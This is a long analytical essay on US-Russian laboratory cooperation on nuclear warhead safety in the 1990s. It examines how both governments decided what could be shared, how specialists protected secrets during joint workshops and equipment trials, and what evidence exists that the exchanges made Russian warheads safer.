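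At least once a year, the Energy Department had to brief the Deputies Committee, a group of second-ranking officials from the national security departments, on the state of the program and the technical value of the exchanges. It also had to tell the committee about any significant expansion or contraction. If members disagreed about the change on security or foreign policy grounds, the question went to the president and the change had to wait, which protected the program from sudden cuts as well as sudden growth.

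Laboratories had their own checks. *A Guide to the Nuclear Arms Control Treaties* (Thomson, 1999) describes an office that Los Alamos set up in June 1999, partly to help ensure that all its dealings with the former Soviet Union and China were consistent with American policy.

These layers mattered because the Department of Energy had an interest in the outcome. It oversaw the American laboratories, whose scientists wanted the work, and was also the main judge of whether the work was safe. The Deputies Committee could correct a lenient judgement, but it saw only occasional summaries, so it was unlikely to notice one careless technical paper.

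Proposals that were not on the list went to Clinton. Until he decided, American experts could hold only the discussions they needed to understand fully what the Russians wanted. For example, if Russian engineers had proposed joint work on how submarine crews keep warheads safe at sea, this would arguably have fallen under the operations of nuclear forces, which were no longer on the list. The Americans could have asked which accidents the Russians had in mind and what help they hoped for, but they could not have described what their own navy did.

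The rule is sensible, because discussing whether to share something can reveal much of it. An American who explains at length why he can't talk about a lock reveals that the lock matters. But presidents have little time, and a minor proposal might never have reached Clinton's desk, so specialists had a strong incentive to describe a new idea as a version of an approved one.

Freedman more or less confirms that the way projects were described mattered. Russian proposals multiplied between the London meeting and the Moscow Protocol, and he recalled that it was hard to work out how to "describe and package" them to satisfy wary officials on both sides. Some of this packaging was surely honest translation from laboratory language, but it also meant that the officials applying the tests depended on summaries by people who wanted the projects approved.

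Clinton set one more condition, unrelated to a project's content. Cooperation could take place only while relations with Russia were positive overall, and its pace and scope would depend on a continuing assessment of Russian foreign and defence policy. There is some logic in this, because the three harm tests become harder to pass as a partner grows more hostile. But a fire in a Russian warhead store would be no less dangerous during a diplomatic crisis, and an accident might be easier to mistake for an attack. The condition allowed officials to stop talking about safety when a misunderstanding would be worst.

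The *Historical Overview*'s list of events, which ends in August 2002, notes that the "current Administration", evidently George W. Bush's, had continued the earlier administration's directive.

### The separate route for secrets

Clinton could not open classified discussions by directive alone, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 limits the sharing of Restricted Data. This is the American legal term for secret information about nuclear weapon design and the production of nuclear material. Hafemeister explains in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* that the government may share such data for mutual defence, but needs a formal Agreement for Cooperation to share it with a country outside a mutual defence agreement.

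In the defence authorisation acts for fiscal years 1993 and 1994, Congress let the US government negotiate an agreement with Russia to share limited amounts of secret information that both countries considered useful for monitoring. This authority was fairly narrow. It would easily cover data on the size of a stockpile, but a classified discussion of how a warhead behaves in a fire might not have counted as monitoring.

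The agreement was to be part of talks known as Safeguards, Transparency and Irreversibility. (These were largely separate from the laboratories' Surety Technology Initiative, which has the same initials.) The presidents set up a working group in January 1994, and in September they agreed to exchange detailed information on their total stocks of warheads and nuclear material. The *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (1995), issued in May and printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, added regular exchanges of information on the safety and security of those stocks. The presidents promised to seek an agreement for cooperation "in the shortest possible time", and no information would be exchanged until the necessary arrangements were in force.

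The exchange never began. Hafemeister, whose chapter follows events to the end of 2002, writes that Russia broke off the talks in late 1995 and that the two sides did not resume them. The American directive of March 1996 nevertheless describes the agreement as "now being negotiated". Perhaps officials in Washington expected Russia to return to the talks, or perhaps they had not updated the wording. Hafemeister is the better guide to the outcome because he wrote several years later.

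The mistaken sentence matters because Clinton had made an exception for this agreement. Work under it would have been exempt from the ban on classified discussion, but not from the ban on direct applications to weapon design. Without an agreement, the exception could not be used to allow classified exchange.

Some American experts thought the agenda had been too ambitious. Hafemeister also reports three explanations from Matthew Bunn, an American specialist in nuclear security. The Russian government had inherited a long tradition of secrecy, many American officials were just as unwilling to let Russians into American facilities, and the United States never offered Russia a strategic or financial reward large enough to overcome its reluctance. The American officials' unwillingness deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the inspections were supposed to be reciprocal.

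Even if the negotiators had finished, Russia's nuclear exports might have prevented a classified exchange about warheads. The US Atomic Energy Act also required the president to consider whether those exports helped other countries' weapons programs. Russia was building a power reactor at Bushehr in Iran and selling fuel for reactors at Tarapur in India. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permits the export of civilian reactors, but the US government argued that the Iranian project could help Iran acquire nuclear weapons. The sales to India broke the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, although Russia maintained that the reactors needed the fuel for safety reasons.

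### How Russia drew its lines

Ryabev told Hecker that the Russian government had produced "nothing as detailed as PDD-47". Yeltsin gave very general guidance that Russia needed a zero-yield test ban with comprehensive monitoring. Ryabev and Viktor Mikhailov, the minister, discussed what this meant for Minatom, and specialists at the weapons institutes then wrote the detailed instructions. The Foreign Ministry coordinated the work through a group under Grigory Berdennikov.

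Russia had written rules, but the people who wrote them were much closer to the weapons than their US counterparts. The US president approved a list of topics and his departments interpreted it, whereas the Russian president named three political goals and left the institutes to work out which subjects were safe to share.

The instructions could be very brief. When American specialists invited Arkady Brish, a celebrated veteran of VNIIA, to give a series of lectures in the United States, Mikhailov told him that he could explain broad approaches but should not go into details. This was probably enough for Brish, because he had spent much of his life on these weapons and would have known at once when a question came close to a secret. A younger engineer with the same instruction would have had to guess how much he could say.

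Ryabev trusted this sort of experience. He had also vetted projects for the International Science and Technology Center and said he could tell "immediately" which ones were possible. He may well have been right, but nobody else could check how he reached his answers.

Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF described three categories of information, based on who could receive it: some that the Russians could not exchange under any conditions, some that they could exchange only with American specialists, and some that could circulate freely around the world. This simple form of graded sharing closely resembles the agreement's distinction between classified, sensitive and public information. The American list of topics leaves open who may receive which information within a topic. "Ageing of high explosives", for example, could include a chemistry paper for anyone to read, a test report for Sandia alone,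 and a fact about a particular warhead that no foreigner should learn.

The security services also had a say, but it's unclear how much. The early symposia had apparently eased their worries, but Roger Hagengruber of Sandia thought the Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic security agency, later took a harder line because of "nuclear tourism" and because American companies and former officials were trying to profit from the relationship. He was judging the service from outside, and he disliked Washington's growing role in the program, so his explanation is suggestive at best.

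Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF described one specific refusal. His institute wanted to work with the Americans on computer modelling of dismantlement, but "the authorities did not agree". He did not say which authorities, or why. Such a model might record the order in which workers remove parts from a warhead, which would reveal something about its construction. The refusal can't have covered all such modelling, since Hafemeister lists computer modelling of dismantlement facilities among the contracts that went ahead. Perhaps the Russians were willing to model the building but not the warhead.

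### A written list or expert judgement?

Both governments used written rules and judgement, but the Americans put much more of the decision in writing. American officials still had to judge whether a project would "enhance" Russian performance, and the Russian institutes still had to write instructions. The two approaches tend to fail in different ways.

A written list mainly helps people who were not there when it was written. A new official can apply it, another department can challenge the result, and the other country can learn roughly what to expect. But a topic heading is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular fact is. An official may approve a revealing presentation because its title matches the list, or block a harmless one because its title doesn't. People also learn to write titles that match. Voznyuk admitted that his Russian colleagues did something similar, disguising some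 lab-to-lab programs as Nunn-Lugar work because Nunn-Lugar had the funding.

An expert can look at a drawing or test result and notice a problem that no list anticipated. Experts can also decide quickly, which mattered when the laboratories were arranging dozens of small projects. But very few people are qualified, and in the 1990s most of them worked at institutes that badly needed American contracts. The Russian government was therefore relying on people with a financial interest in saying yes, without much of a record by which to check them, though this doesn't mean that they gave secrets away for money.

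Relying on judgement also makes refusals hard for the other side to interpret. When a Russian specialist declined to answer a question, his American colleague could not easily tell whether the subject was secret, the specialist was being cautious, or a security officer had recently changed his mind. The Russians had a milder form of the same problem because the Americans' harm tests were secret.

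The American arrangement seems better for a long program because it could continue after the people who ran it retired. Adding Vorontsova's three audiences to each topic would have improved it further. But the Russian approach may have been the only practical one for the first few meetings, because in 1993 nobody knew enough about what the specialists would want to discuss to write a sensible list.

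### Two proposals put to the tests

At the Sarov workshop on dismantlement in June 2000, specialists from Livermore described how they used a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to dissolve high explosive that had stuck to other components inside American warheads. Jeff Richardson of Livermore recalled the Russians announcing that the United States "has given us a gift". The steps below follow the directive's wording, but the officials who cleared the talk may have reasoned differently.

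1. *Is the topic on the list?* Dissolving explosive is not among the examples, but the examples only illustrate what each area "would include". The work makes dismantlement safer, so it belongs under warhead safety and security. A very strict reader would have sent it to the president.
2. *Is it unclassified?* The solvent is an ordinary chemical. The shape of the components, or the weapon they came from, might be secret, and the speakers would have to leave such things out.
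3. *Does it apply directly to weapon design or military performance?* No. It is a way of taking a warhead apart.
4. *Does it endanger American weapons?* Hardly. Russia learns that explosive sometimes sticks to American components, which is no help in attacking or disabling a warhead.
5. *Does it improve the military performance of Russian weapons?* This is the closest call. A technician who can remove explosive without damaging the part beneath might clean the part and use it again. But that would help Russia to maintain a weapon it already has, and safe maintenance of the Russian stockpile was one of the directive's purposes.
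6. *Does it increase the risk of proliferation?* Only slightly. Someone would first need a warhead to take apart, and getting hold of one is by far the harder step.
7. *Are relations good enough?* In April 2000 Ernest Moniz of the Department of Energy and Ryabev had reported that both countries intended to start new projects, so officials had recent evidence that the answer was yes.

The US Departments of State and Commerce prohibited the transfer of high-speed computers that the Russians had requested. Freedman recalled that the Russians came away from a meeting between Mikhailov and Hazel O'Leary, the US Secretary of Energy, believing that the United States would provide modern machines. Reis tried to change the two departments' minds and failed, and the matter remained a sore point for years. Freedman is the only participant in Hecker's roundtable who mentions the episode, and he does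 not give the departments' reasons.

The directive would have made the request difficult anyway. The list covers algorithms and test problems for parallel computers, but not supplying the machines, so the proposal probably had to go to Clinton. A commercial computer is not classified, and selling one to Russia would not expose an American warhead. The second harm test is much harder to pass. A laboratory that can no longer test its weapons depends heavily on simulating them, and the same machine can model both safety problems and new designs. Nobody in Washington could have promised that it would be used only for safety. Whether the sale would also increase the risk of proliferation depends on who else could use the machine, which the Americans would have found hard to monitor inside a closed city.

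Two of the directive's purposes supported sending the computers. Better computers would have helped Russian scientists stay competent without nuclear tests, and might have made the test ban easier for Moscow to accept. But failing any one of the harm tests was enough to block a proposal, whatever its benefits. Even if the Secretary of Energy had been satisfied, the State and Commerce departments could still have stopped the shipment, because the directive required all cooperation to follow American domestic law.

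Part of what the Russians wanted fit the list. According to the *Historical Overview*, the first working group's topics under the Moscow Protocol included algorithms for solving mathematical problems on massively parallel computers. Russian scientists could therefore work with Americans on methods for these computers, even though the United States would not let them have the machines.

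## How did specialists discuss warheads without revealing their designs?

In Hecker's roundtable, Olga Vorontsova divided information into three classes: what the Russians could never share, what was open to everyone, and what fell in between. She placed most of the work under the 1994 agreement in the intermediate class and counted the procedures for handling such information among the program's achievements.

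A single project usually involved all three classes. For the pit container, for example, anyone could read the international standards, engineers in both countries had to see the fire test results, and Americans would presumably never learn the exact dimensions of a Russian pit. So the specialists could not protect their secrets just by choosing harmless subjects. Within each subject, they had to find a way to share the useful facts without the revealing ones.

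### What anyone could know

Some of the science had been public for decades. John Shaner, who studied shock waves at Los Alamos, recalled in Los Alamos Science that Soviet weapon scientists had been publishing important papers in his field since the late 1950s. The two sides cited each other's work but did not meet until the 1980s.

Specialists could not always discuss results they had published. Vladimir Chernyshev of VNIIEF had co-written a paper on a new approach to controlled nuclear fusion, and at a conference in 1989 Irv Lindemuth of Los Alamos tried to ask him about it. Chernyshev apparently had no permission to talk to Americans about fusion, but he was willing to discuss pulsed power, the technology of delivering very large bursts of electricity. He suggested that the Russians might one day supply the generator for an experiment while the Americans designed the equipment it would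 drive.

The ban made some sense, because a censor can read a paper before it goes to a journal, but nobody can check in advance what its author will say when an expert asks why he rejected another design. Chernyshev's suggestion avoided part of this risk, because each team would need to know what passed between the generator and the equipment, such as the size and timing of the current, but not how the other team had built its half.

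Arkady Brish's lectures raised the same difficulty. His minister had told him to keep to broad approaches, but a good question about a safety device could still have drawn him into warhead design. At Sandia he spoke to a large audience that asked questions. He remembered trying to convey his view of how nuclear weapons help to keep the peace, which he could have shared with anyone, specialist or not. The lectures probably taught the Americans little engineering, but Brish thought such early contacts mattered because they broke down each side's stereotypes of the other.

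In June 2000, in a later exchange open to the whole town of Sarov, John Ruminer, who ran weapons engineering at Los Alamos, described a wildfire that had just burned about 40 percent of the Los Alamos site. He recalled in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *John Ruminer Interview* (2017) that the town's fire chief, Anatoli Kravchenko, then had him speak to the local firefighters, who questioned him for several hours.

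Kravchenko wanted to meet the Los Alamos fire chief, but the towns' sister-city group had no money for it. Ruminer asked the committee that supervised the 1994 agreement to approve a series of visits. Paul White of Los Alamos recalled that its American members agreed without hesitation, because fire threatened places where both countries handled nuclear material. Emergency staff from Los Alamos went to Sarov in 2001, and Kravchenko's team came to Los Alamos in 2003. The two chiefs discussed how to fight a peat fire before Sarov had one. Such talks would have become sensitive only if someone had described what a particular building contained and how long it would withstand a fire.

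### What neither side would tell

Soviet specialists had already needed to protect a secret while working with Americans in 1988, during the Joint Verification Experiment. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons but did not specify how to check their size. Each country estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away, and about 160 claims of cheating had accumulated in Geneva.

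President Reagan wanted the Soviet Union to accept a more accurate method of measuring the power of nuclear tests, which Don Eilers and Don Westervelt of Los Alamos had begun developing in 1975. Workers lower a cable into a hole near the nuclear device, and specialists calculate the explosion's power from the speed of the shock wave along the cable. In 1988 specialists from both countries measured one test in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

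A cable close to an underground nuclear explosion picks up electromagnetic interference. Evgeny Avrorin of VNIITF told Hecker that his side had worried that Americans might extract sensitive information from it. He did not say what information, but the interference presumably carries traces of what happens inside the device in the first instants, before the shock wave has moved far through the rock.

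The Soviet specialists found it hard to describe their worry, because a precise complaint would have pointed to the secret. They solved this by discussing what the measurement needed, which they could do without revealing anything secret. Tracking the shock wave did not require the high-frequency part of the signal, so the two teams could filter it out. The Americans learned the power of the explosion, and the Soviet side never had to say which part of the discarded signal would have given something away.

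Filtering worked because the treaty required only one number, and the revealing part of the signal lay at frequencies that the measurement did not use. For most questions about warhead safety, it is harder to separate the useful information from the revealing information. If an engineer asks why an old component has become dangerous to remove, the answer may be a fact about its material, and a reply that withheld that fact would be useless.

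Specialists also replaced secret objects with stand-ins that would not reveal the design. *Information Barrier Technology For Warhead Dismantlement Transparency* describes demonstrations that VNIITF held in April 1998 under a contract with Sandia. The Russians wanted to show how an inspector could confirm that a closed container held explosive from a warhead, and that workers had then destroyed the explosive. Because the shape of the explosive can reveal a good deal about a warhead's design, VNIITF used a sample that matched a real charge in type, composition and sensitivity, but not in shape.

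The visitors could see which of the four detectors worked. The vapour detector performed worse than the hosts had expected in the cold morning air. The visitors could also watch how a high-pressure jet of water and grit would cut up the explosive. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *WSSX* show VNIITF using model assemblies and experimental samples of nuclear material in the same way.

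Testing on a stand-in mostly postpones the problem of secrecy. The test can show that a detector recognises explosive, but an inspector who used the detector on a real warhead might still learn something secret from the reading. Voznyuk and colleagues left questions of security and classification to be settled before any Russian factory adopted the method.

Sometimes the simplest protection was to move equipment away from secret work. In 1999 Dale Nielsen of Livermore and Jim Toevs of Los Alamos verified for the US Department of Commerce that VNIIEF had taken 16 IBM computers out of its classified areas. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Experts*, this allowed an open computing centre to be set up in Sarov under a separate program to create civilian jobs. Foreign partners could then work with the people using the computers without entering the rooms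 where VNIIEF did its weapons work.

### What the specialists could tell each other

For information in the middle class, the specialists had to decide how much detail the other side needed. This came up early with the pit container, whose designers had to ask about the size and heat of Russian pits. Plutonium produces heat as it decays, so a precise heat figure could have helped a rival estimate how much plutonium a pit contained.

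Jerry Freedman of Sandia recalled that Rady Ilkaev, who led the Russian side of the project, quickly grasped the requirements and separated the essential questions from those they could drop. When the two teams met at Sandia in December 1992, they already had results from preliminary impact and fire tests. Freedman did not explain how they settled the questions of size and heat.

One way is to state a requirement without the design behind it. The Russians could have asked for a container that had a cavity of a certain width and could safely shed a certain amount of heat, with a generous margin on both. The Americans would then have known only upper limits on the pit's size and heat output. A wider margin hides more, but it also makes the container bigger, heavier and more expensive.

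Containers and other external protective equipment suited first meetings because engineers could demonstrate them without the weapon. German Smirnov of VNIIA remembered a 1991 negotiation in Moscow where diplomats talked and weapon specialists watched. When David Nokes of Sandia showed an American container for nuclear munitions, Smirnov concluded at once that Nokes was as much a professional as the Russians were. At the test of the armoured blanket the following May, the Russians could examine the mark where the bullet had failed to penetrate without needing to know what an American warhead under the blanket would have looked like.

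#### Accident response, June 1997

The workshop on accident response in Sarov dealt more directly with the weapon itself. Its American organiser was Roger Ide, who led Livermore's part in the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a US group that responds to nuclear emergencies. The participants discussed how each country organised its response, and how to assess an accident, predict and limit its consequences, train teams and handle damaged weapons safely.

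Most of this concerns people, instruments and the spread of contamination, which specialists can discuss without describing a warhead. Damaged weapons are harder to discuss this way, because a team at a crash site has to know what might burn, leak or explode, and that depends on how the weapon is made. Jeff Richardson of Livermore thought it remarkable that the two sides could discuss such sensitive topics at all, but he listed only the headings. The speakers may have kept to advice that applies to any damaged weapon, such as how far back to keep people and what to measure before touching anything. Such advice would be useful training, but it would not tell an American team what to do with a particular Russian warhead.

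#### AMIS, T-1 and TOBOS

In 1998 Sandia and VNIIA began planning experiments on monitoring stored warheads, to detect intruders sooner and count the weapons more reliably. VNIIA worked with other Russian institutes and companies on AMIS, a system that monitors a warhead inside its container. (Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA says the "A" stands for "Automated", which matches the Russian name, but a paper he wrote with American and Russian colleagues uses "Advanced".) Sandia was developing its own equipment, the T-1, which *SNL/VNIIEF Storage Monitoring Collaboration* describes as an electronic sensor platform. Sandia also tested the T-1 alongside a radio tag made by VNIIEF.

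VNIIA refitted a building in southern Moscow as the first test site, which opened in December 1999. A real Russian depot could not be used because visitors would have seen how many warheads it held, how the guards worked and where the alarms were. Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, in *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, call the site an unclassified representation of what happens at a Ministry of Defence store. It reproduced the work done at a store and did not have to copy the layout of any actual depot.

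In a demonstration, a truck delivered a container and a crane unloaded it. Staff inspected it, attached a monitoring device and entered the container in the inventory. They then moved it to a vault, where the device regularly reported to control rooms on the site and at VNIIA's main laboratory, 15 kilometres away. Engineers could rearrange the equipment between tests, and officials from Minatom and the Ministry of Defence could see whether the equipment would interfere with normal work.

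Sandia then supplied a T-1 for VNIIA to test, and VNIIA supplied an AMIS for Sandia to test. Sviridov said the tests had proved that both systems worked and did much the same job.

Handing over a device reveals more about it than a report would, because the other side can open it and look for ways to defeat it. But the equipment was attached to the container, so it revealed little about the warhead. AMIS was also still a prototype. Sandia's engineers would have learned something much more dangerous if VNIIA had supplied the alarms that were guarding Russian depots. The exchange was also even, since each laboratory exposed its own work to the other's criticism.

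VNIIA reported the test results to the 12th Main Directorate, which had custody of Russia's warheads. After long discussions, the directorate offered to take part in a larger project, TOBOS, whose Russian name means roughly "technologies for ensuring the safety of dangerous systems". It chose a Ministry of Defence research centre in northern Saint Petersburg for the trials. Specialists there tested versions of AMIS for storage sites, road vehicles and trains.

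The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Department of Defense, also took part. As far as Sviridov knew, this was the only project under the agreement in which both countries' laboratories and military agencies were all active. TOBOS ran during the agreement's second five years, and VNIIA was still describing its transport work in *Russian technologies to provide security and monitoring of NW containers during transportation* (2005).

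The trials moved closer to real warheads in stages. The engineers first worked in a mock depot run by a laboratory, then at a military research centre, where the people who would use the equipment could try it themselves. The Russians did not need to let Americans into a working depot at either stage.

#### Taking warheads apart, June 2000

The Sarov workshop on dismantlement dealt with work on the weapon itself. Specialists wanted to know what goes wrong when workers take apart a warhead after decades in service. Its materials may have reacted with one another, and its parts may have changed shape or stuck together. A full answer would describe the warhead's materials, order of assembly and design weaknesses.

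The American delegation included engineers from all three weapons laboratories and from Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. Ruminer had organised the meeting with Vladimir Afanasiev of VNIIEF by telephone, through an interpreter. The two sides exchanged their topics and translated papers beforehand, and classification officers reviewed the American talks. Ruminer told the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies that, as far as he knew, nobody at the workshop said anything they were supposed to keep secret.

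The first day was stiff because nobody knew who the speakers were. Weapon scientists met at conferences and read each other's papers, but weapons engineers had never met their counterparts. From the second day, at Ruminer's suggestion, each speaker began by explaining what he did, and people asked questions more freely as the week went on. The interpreters told the Americans that the engineers from Sarov and Snezhinsk were accusing each other of not being open, so the Russians evidently disagreed among themselves about how much they could say.

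Procedures were fairly easy to share. The Russians explained that a doctor checked every worker's physical and mental condition before each shift. The Americans relied more on workers to report concerns about themselves and their teammates. The Russians found this hard to believe until Ruminer produced figures showing that workers did report such concerns. Managers in either country could use these facts, which reveal nothing about a warhead.

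Accidents were harder to discuss. The Americans described serious incidents, including a dropped weapon and a fire in the room where people were working, and explained how they had changed their procedures. The Russians described no incidents and said they had never had an accident during dismantlement, by which they meant that no explosive had ever detonated.

The two delegations were using the word "accident" differently, and an American who missed this would have misunderstood the Russian record. The organisers of the first symposia had wanted a glossary to prevent this kind of confusion. According to Lab-to-Lab, specialists had been building a common vocabulary since the Joint Verification Experiment and the test-ban talks in Geneva. Agreed terms can also protect secrets, because a speaker who knows exactly what a question means can prepare an answer and stop there, whereas a misunderstanding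 leads to further explanation that no classification officer has reviewed.

The most useful American talk was by Livermore's Jerry Dow, on dissolving stuck explosive. He reported on several years of work comparing possible solvents, including their effects on the environment. Ilkaev had raised this problem at Los Alamos in December 1992, and White remembered the interpreter's words well enough to recognise the talk as a direct answer. Dow could be thorough because the results were about how a solvent acts on explosive, so he did not have to describe the shape or purpose of the part underneath.

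Reviewing each talk in advance could not control what the audience inferred. Ruminer came to believe that corrosion was a much bigger problem for the Russians than for the Americans, although nobody had told him so directly. A Russian remark about how some weapons smelled when opened let the Americans guess which gases had formed, and from that something about the materials. A reviewer who reads one paper at a time can easily miss what an expert will infer from a week of talks and dinners.

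The Russians also limited what their guests could see, showing them a laser facility, a museum and the countryside. Ruminer would have preferred to see where VNIIEF heated and cooled weapon parts or tested how sensitive explosives were, and he hoped to do so on a later trip. He also wanted a second workshop, which never took place, to discuss instruments that could sample the gas inside a warhead before anyone opened it.

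### Why dismantlement waited until 2000

The participants mostly attribute the long wait for the Sarov workshop to the need to build trust. Ruminer said both governments were at first reluctant to let weapons engineers discuss the safety of actual warheads, but that five to seven years of exchanges on science and materials gradually changed this. White added that many senior Minatom officials had come from the laboratories and attended the meetings themselves, so the people giving permission could see how the specialists behaved.

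The laboratories had also chosen to begin with easier work. VNIIA's first package of proposals covered subjects such as materials science, the physics of fast processes and safety components. Serious discussion of them under the agreement began only after Russian specialists toured the American laboratories in November and December 1995.

Starting small limited the damage a mistake could do. If a Russian security officer had objected to something in a materials contract, the two sides could have dropped that contract and kept the others. A careless remark about the inside of a warhead in 1993 might have ended the whole program.

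But trust does not account for all of the delay. In 1992 the Americans may not have had a good answer to Ilkaev's question. In December 1993, a year after he asked it, Von Holle (1993), in *Pantex Site*, reported to a US government safety board that a review group had refused to let Pantex go ahead with a process for dissolving explosive from one type of warhead, because too many technical issues were unresolved. An American who described the method to the Russians then would have been recommending a process that his own country did not yet consider safe enough to use.

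Scheduling added to the delay. Ruminer dated the official approval for the workshop to 1997 or 1998. He and Afanasiev then set roughly three dates, the first in early 1999, and postponed them all for reasons he could not remember. The Los Alamos wildfire nearly forced another postponement. So the organisers needed two or three years to hold the meeting, after the governments had taken roughly five to agree to it.

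Meanwhile, Russian workers kept dismantling warheads. If they maintained even their early-1990s rate of 2,000 a year, they had dismantled about 15,000 before the Americans answered Ilkaev's question.

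## Did the exchange make warheads safer, and what did it give away?

The exchange probably made some Russian warheads somewhat safer, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Its defenders usually point to disasters that did not happen. Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, wrote that in nearly 25 years none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex had come true. There had been no serious nuclear accident, and nobody had stolen, sold or diverted a weapon. He had helped start the nuclear cooperation between the two countries and was describing all of it, not just the 1994 agreement.

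The absence of a serious warhead accident is weak evidence that the exchange made warheads safer, because such accidents are rare anyway. Suppose that without the exchange Russia had a 5 percent chance of one each year. It would then have had a 60 percent chance of avoiding one throughout the agreement's ten years. Halving the yearly risk would have raised that chance only to 78 percent, so a decade without an accident could not show whether the exchange had reduced the risk. Russian crews had already returned about 6,000 warheads to Russia without a serious incident before the laboratories held their first symposium.

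It is more useful to ask what changed at Russian sites.

### What Russia received and used

German Smirnov of VNIIA told Hecker that deliveries of railcars and other equipment had let Russia destroy surplus warheads faster, though Nunn-Lugar was supplying much the same equipment. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* says Nunn-Lugar aid sped up Russian compliance with START I, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, by as much as two years. That is little evidence about warhead safety, because the treaty did not require Russia to dismantle warheads.

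There is also a dispute about whether the equipment came in time. Christopher Paine, a former Senate aide who later ran the nuclear program at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks most of it came too late. In *Christopher Paine Oral History*, an interview for Columbia University, he said the warheads had gone back to Russia before the railcars and canisters arrived. He is right about the tactical weapons, which had left Ukraine by May 1992. But long-range warheads kept leaving Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan until 1996, according to Woolf, and the Arms Control Association counts more than 3,300 that moved with Nunn-Lugar help.

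The best evidence of a lasting change comes from Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA, who said that after the TOBOS warhead-monitoring trials ended, work continued at Russian Ministry of Defence facilities to put some of the tested technologies into use. The ministry could have dropped the equipment when the joint project ended. However, Sviridov had worked on the system himself, and he did not say which parts the ministry adopted or at how many sites.

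Other results are harder to trace. Jeff Richardson recalled that the Russians at the Sarov workshop called the American method of dissolving stuck explosive a gift, but he did not say whether any Russian plant later used it. The laboratories also developed ways for one country to confirm that the other had dismantled a warhead. Paul White of Los Alamos said neither government ever put these to practical use. The agreement was supposed to make warheads safer in both countries, yet nobody in Hecker's roundtable names a Russian procedure that an American plant adopted.

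The rest of the case for the exchange is participants' judgements. John Ruminer of Los Alamos said the Americans left Sarov confident that Russian dismantlement procedures were as rigorous as their own and the paperwork as onerous. But if he was right, the Russians had less to gain from American advice on procedures. He was judging from talks and conversations, because his hosts had not shown him a warhead being taken apart.

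Arkady Brish of VNIIA said that without the discussions with the Americans, weapon safety "would have been unjustifiably ignored". But Rady Ilkaev remembered that most Russian weapon specialists already wanted better technical safeguards after Chernobyl. The exchange may therefore have sped up work that Russia would have done anyway. That would still have been useful in the 1990s, when Russian laboratories were short of money.

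Almost all of these witnesses ran the program or worked for laboratories that it paid. Yuri Barmakov, the director of VNIIA, admitted that curiosity and "materialistic interest" had first attracted his institute. Such witnesses know the most about what happened, but they also have reasons to remember it as a success.

### What outside reviewers found

The National Research Council's *Scientific and Technical Cooperation* (2005), a chapter of a report by a joint committee of American and Russian experts, comes closest to an independent verdict on the agreement. The committee concluded that work under the 1994 agreement and several larger programs contributed "substantially to nonproliferation goals", but gave no figures for the risk of accident or theft. A footnote to that conclusion refers readers to web pages of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of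 Energy that oversaw the American weapons laboratories. Nonproliferation is also a different goal from warhead safety, since a warhead that burns in a railway accident may spread plutonium over a town without helping another country build a bomb.

The committee was much less happy with how the two governments managed their joint nonproliferation work in general. Russian scientists complained that they had little say in defining projects, and American scientists called their assignments "numbingly bureaucratic" and left them as soon as they could. This suggests that the most able people on both sides were spending their time elsewhere, though it does not show that the projects failed.

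Woolf, writing for the Congressional Research Service, describes Russian warhead security but does not try to assess what the exchange contributed to it. General Eugene Habiger, then head of the US Strategic Command, visited Russian warhead stores in October 1997 and June 1998. He found fewer high-tech devices and many more guards than at American bases, and said he had no serious concerns. But the Russians showed him only stores for long-range weapons, so he learned nothing about the tactical weapons, which were more numerous and in some cases small enough to carry.

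Alexander Lebed, a former head of Russia's Security Council, alleged in September 1997 that the authorities could not find 100 of 250 portable nuclear charges. He appeared to withdraw the claim a few weeks later. The White House said it had no credible information that any Russian weapon had ever been on the black market. A foreign general's tour of the strategic weapons stores could not have shown whether the portable charges were missing.

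Woolf also reports several other changes that could have reduced the risk of theft. Russia moved its tactical warheads from several hundred storage sites into perhaps fewer than a hundred, so it had fewer sites to guard. It began screening the troops who handled nuclear weapons for psychological, drug and alcohol problems. As the economy recovered, it started paying their wages again, and in 2002 American intelligence analysts wrote that their concerns about these troops had eased somewhat. Regular pay may well have done more than workshops to keep guards honest.

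The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined foreign visits to the American laboratories but not the safety of Russian warheads. So none of these three bodies measured a change in accident or theft risk. Measuring one would have been difficult because Russia kept the size of its stockpile and the details of its depots secret. Smaller measurements might have been possible. VNIIA, for example, could have timed how long guards took to notice a mock intruder before and after the new sensors were installed. The yearly briefings that Clinton required had to assess only the exchanges' "technical value".

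### What the United States learned

The 1996 directive lists a better understanding of Russia's nuclear weapons program among the purposes of cooperation. The White House also ordered that "all information learned as a result of our cooperative efforts" go to the relevant agencies. Clinton addressed the directive to the Director of Central Intelligence, among other officials. The United States was prepared to tell the public that the cooperation program existed, but kept the paragraph about learning from it secret.

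This order appears to conflict with Article 6 of the 1994 agreement, which let the receiver use information only for the agreement's purposes. Suppose VNIIA sent Sandia a marked report on the alarms in a test depot. An American analyst who used it to estimate how well Russia guarded its real depots would arguably have broken that rule, even if the report never left the US government. Clinton required cooperation to respect American international obligations, so officials could have read his order as excluding such cases, but it is unclear whether they did.

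Americans could also learn things that no Russian had meant to tell them. *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, quotes a Russian engineer at the Sarov workshop who said that "nuclear weapons stink when taken apart". This is evidently the remark about smells from which the American delegation guessed what gases had formed inside Russian warheads. Nobody stopped him from making it, probably because it sounds like a joke.

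Such knowledge did not always harm the side that gave it away. In 1987 Paine and other Americans from outside the executive branch visited a Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk, which American intelligence had watched only from a distance. When he returned, he told CIA analysts that the radar did break a treaty, but that it was falling apart and was no threat. The disclosure gave the Americans one less reason to fear the Soviet Union.

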